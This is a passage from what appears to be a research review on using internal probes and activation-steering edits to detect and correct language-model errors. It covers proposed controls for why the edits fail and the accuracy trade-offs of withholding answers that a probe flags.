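The model may not know the answer. This is likely true of many of the trivia errors, since the smallest models in that study were right only about 10% of the time. Missing knowledge can't explain Liu's overthinking errors, because the model answered those questions correctly in most of its other attempts.

Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one token, so a badly calibrated edit could explain their result. Poor calibration is a less convincing explanation for Liu's results, which cover several layers and strengths and include edits that changed many answers. But Liu's edits could have been strong enough to disrupt reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded, because at a typical strength the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation and was applied throughout the answer.

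The correction may instead lie in a subspace that these methods didn't search. Liu's subspaces of rank 3 and 5 don't rule this out, because Liu built them from probe weights and related directions. Miglani and colleagues did search elsewhere, by learning a vector that made the model assign more probability to a reference solution. The vector was nearly perpendicular to their probe direction (cosine 0.108), but with this edit the model solved only 5 of 30 problems, down from 15, and only 9 of its programs compiled, down from 26. Making the reference text more probable evidently didn't help the model write its own program.

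That vector was also the same for every program, so it couldn't have supplied different repairs for different programs. Liu's one positive result comes from a small neural network whose edit varies with the input. It was trained to turn activations from overthinking errors into ones like those from right answers. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 right answers wrong, a gain of 2.8 points with a p-value of 0.025. After so many other attempts on the same questions, a result of this size could easily be chance.

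KAPPA is stronger evidence that a correction has to depend on the question, but it differs from ordinary steering in two ways. It edits a different subspace, and it makes a separate edit for each question. To test which difference matters, one could average KAPPA's edits over many questions and add that average to every activation. If the fixed edit worked as well, the choice of subspace would explain the gain, whereas if it failed, the edit would need to vary with the question.

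| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answer | Sample many answers without an edit | None is right |
| The edit was badly calibrated | Vary the strength, layer and token | Some setting corrects more answers than it breaks, also on new questions |
| The correction lies in another subspace | Learn a fixed edit by running the later layers | It corrects new errors that the probe direction doesn't |
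| The correction depends on the question | Compare each question's own edit with the average edit | Only the question's own edit works |

A further control would apply to each question the KAPPA edit computed for a different question. This keeps the size and subspace of the edits but removes the information about the right answer, so any remaining gain must come from something else. A second test would set the prediction scores to the known right option. If the model still chose wrongly, a more accurate knowledge probe wouldn't help.

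When the model reasons before it answers, the timing of a correction also matters. At the end of the prompt, samples that will reach right and wrong answers have identical activations, because the model has read the same text. They diverge only through the words it samples afterwards. An edit near the end of the reasoning may come too late, since attention can still retrieve the mistaken reasoning from earlier tokens. For overthinking errors, one could copy activations from a successful attempt into a failed one at several points to find out how long the model remains correctable.

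### Using detection without correction

An error probe can still help decide which answers to withhold. In the model that Kirin studied, withholding the 30% of answers that the probe scored as least reliable raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. Sadeghi and Becker steered toward "unknown" only when their probe flagged a question, and compared this with steering every question at the same loss of correct answers. In LLaMA, abstention on uncertain errors rose by 29 points with the probe and 25 without it. The increases were 25 and 12 points respectively in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma.

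These probes often have little advantage over simpler signals. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters that Roy and colleagues tested, the probability the model gave its own answer detected errors better than the probe, by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC. For code, the probe and the model's confidence were about equally good.

The model's uncertainty about its first answer token is available before the model writes anything, as is a probe's output, though Roy and colleagues argue that this timing is an advantage of the probe. In the PopQA experiment, the probe was better than this uncertainty at finding questions without a right answer among the six, at least when the comparison included abstentions, but it was no better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones.

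Abstention can also withhold many correct answers. On the medical questions, Liu used a probe with an AUROC of 0.61 to withhold 40% of the answers, which raised accuracy on the rest from 66.8% to 72.3%. For every 100 questions, this would withhold about 23 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Majority voting over ten samples reached 72.7% without withholding any answers, but it took ten times as much computation. Drawing the extra samples only for answers the probe flags could reduce that computation.
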